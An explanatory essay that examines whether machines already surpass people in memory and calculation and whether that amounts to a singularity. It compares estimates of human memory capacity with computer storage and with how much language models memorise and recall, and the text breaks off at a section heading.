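# Has artificial intelligence already surpassed humans in memory and calculation, and would that be a singularity?

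## The claim that machines have already overtaken people, and the terms it uses

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point at which progress driven by machines outruns human understanding or control. Writers define it in different ways, and many place it in the future. Some think it has begun. Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, said so in July 2026, according to a University of Sydney article that disputes the statement. A more modest claim is that, because computers plainly remember and calculate well, a singularity has already come in those two fields, whether or not it has come in others.

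### Damien Scott and the field-by-field singularity

"Human-Level AI Are Probably A Lot Closer Than You Think", an article on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, makes the modest version of the claim. It reports an interview that Damien Scott, then a graduate student at Stanford University, gave to the online magazine Inverse. According to the article, calculators already outperform people, and AI will outperform the world's best radiologists within two or three years. The article concludes that the singularity is under way in each specialty and industry that AI affects, and that AI will soon affect all of them.

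The article directly quotes only Scott's forecast that there will be "narrow artificial intelligence domains" in which machines go on improving past the best human. The statements about calculators and radiologists, and the present-tense conclusion that "the singularity is already happening", are in the reporter's words. The reporter may have been paraphrasing Scott or drawing an inference from what Scott said.

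Scott's other remarks to Inverse are more guarded. Scott says that for some people, the singularity is the arrival of an artificial superintelligence with all the capabilities of the human mind and slightly better ones, which "is a big ask". Such a system could also improve itself, and people could no longer understand what it would do or what its objective was. Inverse describes this as the classical version, which may never happen all at once, and also describes a "softer" version in which machines surpass people in one narrow domain after another.

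The calculator fits only the softer version. The article credits Scott with defining the singularity as the moment when humans can no longer predict the motives of AI, and a calculator has no motives. People can also work out on paper what it will display. The radiologists are a weaker example because a better average on certain images falls well short of outdoing the best radiologists at their job. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar forecast about radiologists, and ten years later Knowable Magazine found specialists asking how to combine the precision of AI with the experience and flexibility of humans. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, points out there that even an AI that reads certain images more reliably than a skilled radiologist will make some mistakes that humans would not.

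The article mentions calculation and leaves out memory. Others join the two, among them the economics writer Noah Smith, who remarks in *Superintelligence is already here, today* that people a century ago probably counted both as intelligence. With memory added, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Machines surpass people in memory.
2. Machines surpass people in calculation.
3. When machines surpass people in a field, a singularity has occurred in that field.
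4. So singularities have already occurred, in memory and in calculation.

The conclusion follows if the first three steps hold, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Researchers can test steps 1 and 2 by measuring how much a person recalls and how fast a person multiplies, then comparing the results with those for a machine. Step 3 is a matter of definition, so no measurement of storage or speed can confirm or refute it. For someone who accepts step 3, even a very small lead for machines is enough. Someone who thinks a singularity requires more, such as machines that design better machines, could accept that machines have an enormous lead in both fields and still deny that one has happened.

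The measurements are not quite as simple as they look, though. Before anyone can take them, "machine" and "people" both need a meaning.

### Two kinds of machine, and the units for comparing them

An ordinary computer follows exact instructions that programmers wrote. A pocket calculator is a small computer that does a single job. A language model, the basis of present AI assistants and agents, is a neural network that developers trained to predict text. The network contains a great many numbers, called parameters or weights, which store what the model has learned. Training adjusts these numbers little by little to improve the predictions, so programmers don't choose them individually.

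The usual unit of memory is the bit, the information in one yes-or-no choice. Eight bits make a byte. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so a ten-digit telephone number takes about 33 bits, or a little over four bytes. The usual unit of calculation is the floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of two numbers by a computer. "Floating-point" refers to how the computer stores the numbers, which resembles scientific notation. Multiplying two three-digit numbers is one such operation, while a person doing it on paper by the school method needs nine single-digit multiplications and then must add the results.

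A language model does not automatically gain the calculating ability of the computers it runs on. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) cites reports that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 25,000 specialised chips about 100 days. One chip would have needed nearly 7,000 years. The chips spent that time mostly on additions and multiplications to adjust the model's parameters. This arithmetic gave the model no direct means of multiplying two numbers that a user types in. Similarly, a person's nerve cells do a great deal of processing whether or not that person is good at arithmetic.

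The same distinction applies to storage. A computer retrieves a file from disk exactly as it was saved, while a language model retains a text from its training data only to the extent that the text changed its parameters. Steps 1 and 2 might therefore be true of ordinary computers but need separate evidence for language models.

### Whether a calculator is artificial intelligence

The article argues from calculators to "AI" as if calculators were a kind of AI. Researchers who grade AI systems disagree. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper better known by the phrase "Levels of AGI" in its subtitle, sorts systems by performance and generality. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. For most levels, performance means a system's rank among adults who have the relevant skill. Generality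 separates narrow systems, which do one task or a clearly bounded set of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of mental work, including learning new skills. The examples below come from the paper, and the column for general systems shows their state in 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software; compilers, which translate program code | Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks |
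| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | the chess computer Deep Blue | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | the chess program Stockfish; AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | none |

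Morris and colleagues put the calculator in the top row of this table, Level 0, which is for things they do not count as AI and does not grade performance. On performance alone, a calculator would belong in the bottom row beside Stockfish, since nobody can match it at arithmetic.

That line is hard to justify by the paper's own principles. The first is to judge a system by its capabilities and ignore the process behind them, and by capability a calculator and a chess program look much alike. Learning does not explain the line either, because SHRDLU followed simple rules and is still rated Level 1. Morris and colleagues do call their placement of examples approximate. Excluding calculators also suits their purpose of charting progress towards AGI, because a chart that counted adding machines would have had entries at its highest narrow level before the field of AI existed.

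Other definitions exclude calculators more clearly. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes narrow AI as AI trained for a specific task or family of tasks, and calculators are not trained.

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, offers a term that avoids the dispute. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) defines a "savant" as any computing system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in only one or a few domains. A pocket calculator and a protein-folding predictor both qualify, though they differ enormously in complexity. Sotos contrasts savants with superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Sotos plots an imaginary example of each over twenty domains; the savant beats a human in two, and the superintelligence beats a human in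 seventeen. Some writers call savants "narrow superintelligence", a phrase Sotos avoids partly because it corrupts Bostrom's definition.

The word is useful because it lets someone accept steps 1 and 2 in full without accepting any claim about intelligence in general. Sotos adds that savant software in a domain must exist before superintelligence does, since a superintelligence must by definition excel in that domain too. On this account, superhuman arithmetic is one ingredient of superintelligence, and having it is little evidence of how near the others are. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind report, makes the same distinction. It describes current AI models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, and it does not call systems such as AlphaFold, which are superhuman in a single domain, superintelligent.

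A system's generality can fall anywhere between one domain and nearly all of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five degrees of generality, the highest being an agent that can do all human cognitive tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such schemes, reports their criticism that "Levels of AGI" treats generality as an either-or property. This criticism matters for language models, which do many kinds of work unevenly, but not for the calculator, which does only one kind.

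### Which people the machines have surpassed

*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) opens with a company unveiling a human-level AI. A visitor asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a telephone number, and it fails at both. The makers reply that most people would fail too, so the system is human-level.

How far a calculator is ahead on the same multiplication depends on whom it is compared with. It gives 289,421 at once, which makes it faster and more accurate than an average person working in their head. A person trained in mental arithmetic also gets the right answer, as does an ordinary person with a pencil, who adds 951, 3,170 and 285,300, so the calculator beats them only on speed. It has no lead over a person who has a calculator too. One multiplication is too small to divide among a crowd, but a million people would get through a million multiplications much faster than one person would, so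 the machine's lead over all people together would be far narrower than its lead over any one of them.

Each of these comparisons appears in the literature. Genewein and colleagues place AGI at roughly the level of the median person, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult". Morris and colleagues use percentiles of skilled adults, so when the task is writing English, they count only people who are literate and fluent in it. Scott spoke of "the best human", but in the article that reported the interview, calculators outperform "us", which could mean nearly anyone. The difference doesn't matter for arithmetic, because calculators meet both standards, but it could determine whether machines count as having overtaken people in radiology.

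Tools are harder to account for. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in a comparison may use them, and suggest that the answer depends on the task. A fair test of a self-driving car, for example, might compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since the car would replace such a driver. Genewein and colleagues point out that human performance rises as tools improve. If any tool were allowed, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it. They therefore limit the humans to the technology of 2010. In their usage, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with that technology, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A pocket calculator fails that test even at arithmetic, because the experts of 2010 had computers.

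In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use computers' lead in chess to argue that human intelligence is not general at all. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good by human standards but not compared with the best computers, and a program that beats him is no longer hard to write. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans are bad at chess because evolution fitted them for survival in the physical world and left them poor at tasks that had no bearing on it.

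Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk reject that conclusion. They hold that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little of these and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their reply is strong for calculation, because a person can learn the rules of multiplication completely and still lose to a cheap device that works faster and can store the intermediate results. If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, a machine that passes the human level at arithmetic has passed a low bar, and may have needed very little intelligence.

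The claim about memory depends on the choice of comparison even more than the claim about calculation does, because people have kept written records for thousands of years. A person who forgets a telephone number can look it up in a notebook. If the comparison is with all people together, using their tools, then the world's libraries, disks and data centres all count on the human side. Step 1 can be true only of people who have to remember unaided or with aids simpler than a computer.

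## How much people and computers can store and recall

Manufacturers state a disk drive's capacity, but researchers have to estimate a brain's. Some test how much people remember, while others measure synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, whose strength changes as an animal learns. The results differ by a factor of several hundred thousand. By the smaller estimate, a cheap drive holds thousands of times as much as a person remembers, but by the larger one, a brain holds more than most drives do.

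### Landauer's billion bits

In 1986 Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, measured human memory as engineers measure a telephone line, by comparing the information that goes in with what comes out. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer gathered experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences and short passages of music. The experimenters tested them minutes to days later, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which can detect even a vague memory. Because people can guess some answers correctly, many of the experiments also tested people who had never seen or heard the material, and Landauer counted only the difference between the two groups.

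Scores can be converted into bits. A person who could only guess the answer to a yes-or-no question before studying, but knows it afterwards, has gained one bit. Landauer divided the bits gained by the time spent studying and got nearly the same rate, about two bits per second, for every kind of material.

A person who kept this up for 16 hours a day over 70 years would take in about three billion bits, or some 370 megabytes. Landauer also allowed for forgetting, and made separate estimates from what people must know to perform particular tasks. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) reports that all of these estimates came to around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Merkle warns that the figure is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. The figure also leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle.

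Mollica and Piantadosi estimated that an average adult's knowledge of English takes up 12.5 million bits, or about 1% of Landauer's total of a billion. Nearly all of that is the meanings of some 40,000 words and idioms, at about 300 bits each. The sounds of the words take another 400,000 bits, and grammar takes fewer than 700. The figure for meanings is the weakest, because it assumes that a word's meaning has 300 independent dimensions and that knowing the word supplies one bit on each. Other assumptions give totals from 0.8 million to 41 million bits, the highest of which is about 4% of Landauer's total.

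Landauer's figure might still be too low. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology collected data on typing, puzzle solving and memory contests, and concluded that people take in and act on only about 10 bits per second. At that rate, a person would take in about 25 billion bits, or three gigabytes, in 80 years without sleep. According to BrainFacts (2025), they concluded that everything a person could absorb in a lifetime would easily fit on an average thumb drive. If they are right, Landauer's estimate is at most 25 times too small. However, their ceiling is based on what people can report or act on, so it would miss anything the brain stores that doesn't affect behaviour.

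### Thousands of pictures

Picture experiments seem at first to contradict such a small total. In *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, Standing (1973) showed five students 10,000 snapshots for five seconds each, 2,000 a day. Straight after the last session, the students looked at 160 pairs, each with one old picture and one new one, and wrote down which looked more familiar. They made 27.2 mistakes on average, so they were right 83% of the time. Guesses would be wrong half the time, so 27.2 mistakes imply about 54 guesses and about 106 pictures that the students remembered. At the same rate, they would have remembered about 6,600 of the 10,000.

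Students retained a higher percentage of smaller sets. Two days after seeing 1,000 items, they retained about 880 striking pictures, 770 ordinary ones or 615 words. Standing found no upper limit on the number retained. Each tenfold increase in the number of ordinary pictures shown multiplied the number retained by about 8.5. But people vary, and one volunteer, whom Standing reported separately as atypical, retained only about 250 of 1,000 ordinary pictures.

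Standing's snapshots differed so much that a student could pass the test by remembering only "a wedding". Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008), in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, made the choices harder. Fourteen people looked at 2,500 objects for three seconds each, over five and a half hours, and then picked the picture they had seen from pairs of old and new ones. They chose correctly 92.5% of the time when the new picture showed a different kind of object, 87.6% when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87.2% when it showed the same object in a different state or pose. They did not know beforehand which details would matter, so they must have retained many details of many objects.

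These results need surprisingly few bits. In a model that Brady and colleagues took from Landauer, the brain gives every picture a random code number and can make a mistake only when a new picture shares a code with an old one. Codes of 13.8 bits allow about 14,000 numbers. With 2,500 in use, a new picture has roughly a one-in-six chance of matching an old one. The person then guesses and is wrong half the time, so the error rate is about 8%, close to the observed rate. Allowing for the finer distinctions raises the code to 17.8 bits. Landauer estimated 10 to 14 bits per item for the earlier picture experiments. At 14 bits each, the 6,600 pictures that Standing's students retained come to less than 12 kilobytes.

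Brady and colleagues do not offer this as the true capacity of visual memory, because the codes are only labels that tell pictures apart, without recording what they show. A person who can describe the wedding dress has stored more than a label, but how much more is unclear because recognition tests can make memories look more detailed than they are. *False memories when viewing overlapping scenes* describes an experiment in which people recognised about 85% of 400 pictures of doors. When the experimenters removed the details surrounding the doors, accuracy fell by 20%.

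Picture memory also depends heavily on meaning. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Visual long-term memory is massive, but only if the memories are meaningful*, Roy Shoval, Nurit Gronau and Tal Makovski showed people more than 200 images of objects, some intact and some scrambled. People remembered the intact objects much better, and remembered only a handful of images when they were completely scrambled. Even with intact objects, they were poor at recalling arbitrary details, such as which way a teapot had faced. A disk drive stores scrambled and intact pictures equally accurately.

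### What synapses could hold

Physical estimates of how much a brain can store start from its structure. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) studied how precisely a brain sets the strength of a synapse, because finer control allows a synapse to store more. They used electron microscope images of slices from three rats' hippocampus, a brain region that helps form new memories. Stronger synapses are larger, so the researchers could estimate strength from size.

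Some pairs of synapses connect the same two nerve cells on the same branch. Both synapses in such a pair have received the same signals over their lifetimes, so they should have the same strength, and any difference between them shows how imprecisely that strength is set. In 17 such pairs, the sizes were nearly identical, typically varying by about 8%. Synapses with different histories showed no such match.

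The largest synapse in the whole sample was about 60 times the size of the smallest. With 8% variation, two sizes must differ by about 17% before an ideal observer can tell them apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in experiments on perception. A 60-fold range contains about 26 steps of 17% (log 60 ÷ log 1.17). Twenty-six distinguishable sizes correspond to about 4.7 bits, because 2 to the power 4.7 is about 26.

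The human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, according to *Graceful forgetting* (de Cheveigné, 2025). At 4.7 bits each, they would hold 470 trillion bits, or about 59 terabytes, but this applies a figure from a tiny sample of rat hippocampus to the entire human brain. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, which covers several mammals and uses a different method, finds 1.9 to 3.4 bits per synapse, which would make the total 24 to 43 terabytes. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* assumes ten times as many synapses at 5 to 10 bits each, divides by ten because the brain probably stores things redundantly, and arrives at about 125 terabytes. De Cheveigné adds that the brain may store information in the growth and rewiring of synapses, in other cells, or even in DNA or RNA, with potentially much greater capacity.

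### Why the two estimates are so far apart

The figure of 470 trillion bits is 470,000 times Landauer's estimate. Both could be right, because Landauer estimated how much people remember, while the larger figure estimates how much the brain can hold. Landauer (1988) made this distinction in the title of a reply to a critic of the 1986 estimate, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. Similarly, a one-terabyte drive with only 125 megabytes of files on it still has a capacity of one terabyte.

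A brain is only partly comparable to a drive, because all its synapses are in use and it has no equivalent of a drive's empty space. Many synapses control movement or process sights and sounds, and many may hold copies of the same memory. Landauer's method counts a fact once, however many synapses store it.

Reading a synapse is also much harder than measuring it under a microscope, because synapses often fail to pass signals on. Bartol and colleagues calculate that if a synapse responds to one signal in ten, about 1,300 signals must arrive before the average response settles to the observed precision, which takes nearly 22 minutes at one signal per second. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* similarly argues that only an ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could reach the theoretical maximum, and that what matters in practice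 is how much a network can both store and safely retrieve.

Behavioural tests can underestimate how much a person has stored, because they miss whatever the person cannot retrieve. De Cheveigné reports that memory researchers disagree about whether the brain discards anything, since forgetting might mean losing access to a memory that is still there.

### Working memory, and the chimpanzee that beat the students

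At any moment, people can use only a tiny part of what they know. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the limit of short-term memory at about seven chunks, where a chunk is whatever a person treats as one item. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argues for a limit of four and notes that Miller meant seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. A city's three-digit dialling code is three chunks to someone who has just moved there, but becomes one after a month of use. Long-term knowledge therefore lets people hold more information in short-term memory, so a limit of four chunks can't be converted into a fixed number of bits.

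Popular accounts sometimes say that chimpanzees have better working memory than people. The claim comes from experiments that Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University published in 2007. Five numerals appeared at scattered places on a touchscreen, and white squares covered them after a fraction of a second. The chimpanzee or person then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals beneath them. When the numerals were visible for 650 milliseconds, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu and a group of university students both succeeded about 80% of the time. At 210 milliseconds, which is too short for the eyes to move around the screen, Ayumu still scored about 80%, while the students fell to about 40%.

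The first experiment compared Ayumu, who had practised for a long time, with students who had not. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) trained two people on the task, and they reached Ayumu's level. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) trained two university students, who did substantially better than Ayumu. Ayumu's score is remarkable for any animal, but it comes from one exceptional individual and is not evidence that chimpanzees in general can hold more in mind than people can.

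A computer's main memory, which holds the programs and data in use, is its closest equivalent to working memory. An ordinary laptop has 16 gigabytes of it. A person's working memory holds far less, for any reasonable estimate of how much information is in a chunk.

### What trained memorisers achieve

Practice also greatly improves long-term memory for arbitrary material. *An introduction to memory competitions, records and techniques* (2025) lists the modern records. In one hour, competitors have memorised the order of 35 packs of cards, or a number more than 3,000 digits long. One competitor memorised a sequence of 145 words in five minutes. Others have recited tens of thousands of digits of pi, with no time limit on memorising them.

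The hour-long records look less impressive when measured in bits. The order of one shuffled pack carries about 226 bits, so 35 packs carry about 7,900, or 2.2 bits per second. A 3,000-digit number carries about 10,000 bits, or 2.8 per second. Over an hour, the best memorisers in the world thus store random material only a little faster than the average rate that Landauer found for ordinary people. They are faster in shorter events. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the 2024 paper in which Zheng and Meister set out their limit of 10 bits per second, gives the five-minute record for binary digits as 1,467, or about 5 bits per second.

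The comparison slightly understates what the champions do. They have to reproduce every item in order, while many of Landauer's volunteers only had to recognise the right answer. Competitors also typically turn cards and digits into images and place them along a familiar route, so they store the images and the route as well as the digits. Even so, 3,000 digits come to about 1,250 bytes, which a drive can write in a small fraction of a second and read back unchanged years later.

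### How a computer stores and finds a record

A drive divides its space into blocks, often of 4,096 bytes each, and gives each block a number as its address. The operating system keeps a table that lists the addresses of the blocks for each file name. To open a file, the computer looks up the name, sends the addresses to the drive and receives the contents of those blocks. It does not need to look at any other block, and it does not use the meaning of the contents to find them.

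Drives hold bits as magnetised spots or trapped electric charge, and both weaken over time. When a computer copies a file, its circuits read each bit as a 0 or a 1 and write it to the copy at full strength. Small disturbances therefore do not build up from one copy to the next, unlike the changes people make when they retell a story.

Sometimes a bit does flip. Computers repair such errors with extra bits, and a code that Richard Hamming published in 1950 shows how. Number seven bits from 1 to 7, and let bits 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data. Bits 1, 2 and 4 are check bits, which the computer sets so that each of these groups contains an even number of ones:

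- Check 1 covers bits 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers bits 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers bits 4, 5, 6 and 7.

If bit 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail and check 1 passes. The numbers of the failed checks add up to the position of the error, 2 + 4 = 6, so the computer flips that bit back. Modern drives use stronger codes that can repair many errors in one block.

Errors that remain after correction are very rare. Manufacturers commonly rate large hard drives at no more than one unreadable block for every 10^15 bits read. That is 125 terabytes, or more than four complete readings of a 30-terabyte drive. When correction fails, the drive normally reports an error, whereas a person whose memory fails may recall something false and feel sure of it. Whole drives do break down, so people keep copies of important data on several.

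When a computer doesn't have a record's address, it can look it up in an index. To search a billion customer records by surname, it uses a sorted list of surnames with the address of each record. It looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats. Thirty steps are enough, because halving a billion thirty times leaves about one. Databases use a refinement of this method that reads the disk only a few times.

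### The comparison in numbers

A billion bits is 125 megabytes, so a one-terabyte drive holds 8,000 times what Landauer estimated an average adult remembers. If his estimate is off by up to a factor of ten in either direction, the drive still holds between 800 and 80,000 times as much.

By the physical estimate, the brain's 59 terabytes would fill 59 of the same one-terabyte drives. By mid-2025, Seagate was selling 30-terabyte hard drives, which hold about half as much as the brain, and Kioxia had announced a solid-state drive of about 245 terabytes, which would hold about four times as much. A data centre with 10,000 of the 30-terabyte drives would hold about 5,000 times as much as one brain.

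| What the estimate covers | Source | Bits | Bytes | Compared with a one-terabyte drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of English | Mollica and Piantadosi | 12.5 million | 1.6 megabytes | drive holds 640,000 times as much |
| What an adult remembers | Landauer's 1986 estimate | about 1 billion | 125 megabytes | drive holds 8,000 times as much |
| 100 trillion synapses at 4.7 bits | Bartol and colleagues, for the bits per synapse | 470 trillion | 59 terabytes | brain holds 59 times as much |
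| 1,000 trillion synapses at about 1 bit | *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* | about 1,000 trillion | 125 terabytes | brain holds 125 times as much |

The choice of estimate matters even more when comparing computers with all people together. By Landauer's figure, eight billion people remember about one exabyte (a million terabytes) in total, which would fit on about 33,000 of the 30-terabyte drives. By the synapse figure, storing it all would take about 16 billion drives.

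Landauer's figure is the fairer one for judging whether machines surpass people in memory, because that claim is about what people can recall, and nobody can save a file to a synapse. By that measure, ordinary computers far surpass people at storing records exactly. Step 1 of the argument is therefore true of exact storage, though remembering involves more than that.

### What capacity leaves out

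People can recall a whole song from a few notes, or a name from a face seen from the side. They find the memory from part of its contents, without an address. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a simple network that does the same. Each unit in the network is either on or off, and the connection between any two units depends on how often they are in the same state in the patterns the network has learned. When the network is given a damaged pattern, each unit in turn switches on or off depending on the states of the other units and its connections to them, until nothing changes. The network usually ends up in the complete pattern.

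Recall from partial cues reduces how much a network can store. A Hopfield network of 1,000 units can recall at most about 140 random patterns, or 140,000 bits, and needs some 500,000 connections to do so. That is less than 0.3 bits per connection, although each connection can take more than a hundred different values. If the brain works in a similar way, this reduction may explain much of the gap between the two estimates. Software can give a computer this kind of recall too, as photo programs do when they find a face, but a bigger drive alone cannot.

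People also retain the gist of things, such as what a conversation was about after they have forgotten its wording. De Cheveigné compares memory to a diary that may never exceed 1,000 words. To add each day's entry, the writer must condense everything already there, so the notes must stay useful after repeated condensing. An average temperature, for example, is of little use unless the writer also records how many days it covers, because the writer needs that number to combine it correctly with another average.

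Condensing loses detail, but it also produces general ideas. De Cheveigné cites Funes, a character in a story by Jorge Luis Borges, who remembers everything and is troubled that the dog at 3:14 should have the same name as the dog at 3:15. Funes resembles a computer in storage capacity and outdoes every real person, yet he can barely generalise.

De Cheveigné gives reasons for discarding information even when there is room to store it. One is the time it takes to search. Without an index, comparing every memory with every other takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of memories, so ten times as many memories take a hundred times as long. Another is that old information tends to become less relevant. If a person always gives half of their attention to today and divides the other half among the whole past, today's events will get a quarter tomorrow and an eighth the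 day after. Library loans, visits to web pages and citations of scientific papers decline over time in roughly this way.

Human forgetting partly follows the same pattern, so the memories a person is most likely to need stay easy to recall. But people also forget birthdays and telephone numbers they would rather remember. A drive keeps everything until a person or a program deletes it, and whoever writes the program has to decide what to keep.

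## How language models remember

A system built on a language model keeps information in three places. Its parameters hold what the model learned in training. Its context window holds the text of the current conversation or task. Outside stores, such as files, databases and web pages, hold text that the system can search for and copy into the window. A model can be far ahead of people in one of these kinds of memory and behind them in another.

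### What training leaves in the parameters

Training software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model in order. At each point, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The software then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This process doesn't store sentences at specific memory addresses. A fact that appears in thousands of documents moves the parameters the same way thousands of times, while one that appears once may have almost no lasting effect.

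A language model also retrieves facts by prediction. A question enters the network as lists of numbers, the parameters transform them at each layer, and the last layer gives probabilities for the first token of an answer. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. If the model learned the fact well in training, the right token gets nearly all the probability. If not, another token still gets the highest probability, and the system may produce a fluent wrong answer. Unlike a storage drive, the prediction procedure has no step that reports a failed read. Developers can train a model to output "I don't know", but that reply is also a prediction and can be wrong.

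### How many bits a parameter holds

A model that correctly gives the value of 2 to the power 100 may have memorised the number or calculated it, so a correct answer does not prove that the model stored it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, removed this ambiguity by training models on random data, which contain no pattern to work out. (The lead author, John Morris, is not the Morris of "Levels of AGI".) Each item was a string of 64 tokens drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Each token carried 11 bits, so each item carried 704 bits.

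The researchers measured how much of this a model had stored by using the link between prediction and compression. An ideal code uses few bits for a token the model rates as likely and many for one it rates as unlikely. Without any information about the data, the code needs 11 bits for every token. If the trained model gives the right token a probability of one half, the code needs one bit for that token, so the model must hold the other ten. Adding up these savings over the whole data set gives the total stored.

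The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, and the researchers trained each size on larger and larger data sets. Models stored small sets completely, but with larger sets the total amount stored reached a maximum. This maximum grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits for each. By that figure, a model with a million parameters is full after about 5,000 items. Recording each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average stored per parameter only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision did not increase how much the models could store.

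Other experiments give lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on artificial facts, each consisting of a name, an attribute and a value, and found a limit of 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the 2025 method to random labels with another family of models and got about 0.8 bits. Capacity per parameter evidently depends on the model's design, its training and the kind of material.

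A model with a trillion parameters would hold about 450 gigabytes at the 2025 rate of 3.6 bits per parameter, 250 gigabytes at 2 bits, and about 100 gigabytes at 0.8 bits. All three amounts would fit on a one-terabyte drive, and even the smallest is 800 times Landauer's estimate of what an adult remembers. These figures are a large extrapolation, though, because a trillion parameters is 50,000 times as many as the largest model in the random-data experiments had.

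Even 450 gigabytes is small beside the training data. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has room for about one bit per 500 tokens. When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real text, the models stored individual passages until they were full. With still more data, they stored less about each passage and predicted unfamiliar text better. This may be because a full model can take in more only by sharing information between passages, so it has to learn what they have in common. De Cheveigné's diary-keeper similarly has to condense old entries to make room for new ones.

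### Recalling facts and inventing them

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested recall with 1,400 questions about facts that reasoning cannot supply, such as the year a university opened. A model might guess the era, but picking the right year from the remaining 500 or so takes about nine bits of stored information. Li compared 93 open-weight models, whose developers have published the parameters, ranging in size from 135 million parameters to 1.6 trillion. Each time size grew by the same factor, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount. Newer models recalled no more than older ones of the same size, although small models had become much better at reasoning. This pattern fits a physical limit on storage. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist whom other papers had cited only 10 to 50 times.

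The most informative current test, AA-Omniscience from the testing company Artificial Analysis, also counts wrong answers. It began with 6,000 questions in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) gives a sample question, which asks for the year when Paul Redding, a philosopher, coined the expression "the myth of the endogenously given". The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

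In November 2025, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that the best model had a net score of 4.8 and that only three models scored above zero. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 67. The improvement is probably larger than it looks, because the new version dropped questions that had become too easy.

Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, so its net score of 67 implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong. It declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%. When it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time (12 times in 21), while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did so only 4% of the time. A model that knows little can also have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B is far too small to hold many facts, but its rate of 8% is one of the lowest, so it must usually have declined when it lacked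 the answer.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes the same trade-off on another set of questions. Most leading models answered many of the questions but also invented many answers, which is usually called hallucination. The more cautious models invented fewer answers but also withheld some that would have been right, and no model combined wide coverage with few inventions. The paper conjectures that models are poor at distinguishing what they have stored from what they are making up.

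Progress has also been uneven. Programmers build on ready-made bundles of code called packages, and language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) collected about 40,000 answers from each of five models and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. The best model of 2024 also had a rate of 3.6%. The five did not include the strongest models of late 2026, so the result mainly applies to the cheaper and older models that many people still use.

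### Reciting the training text

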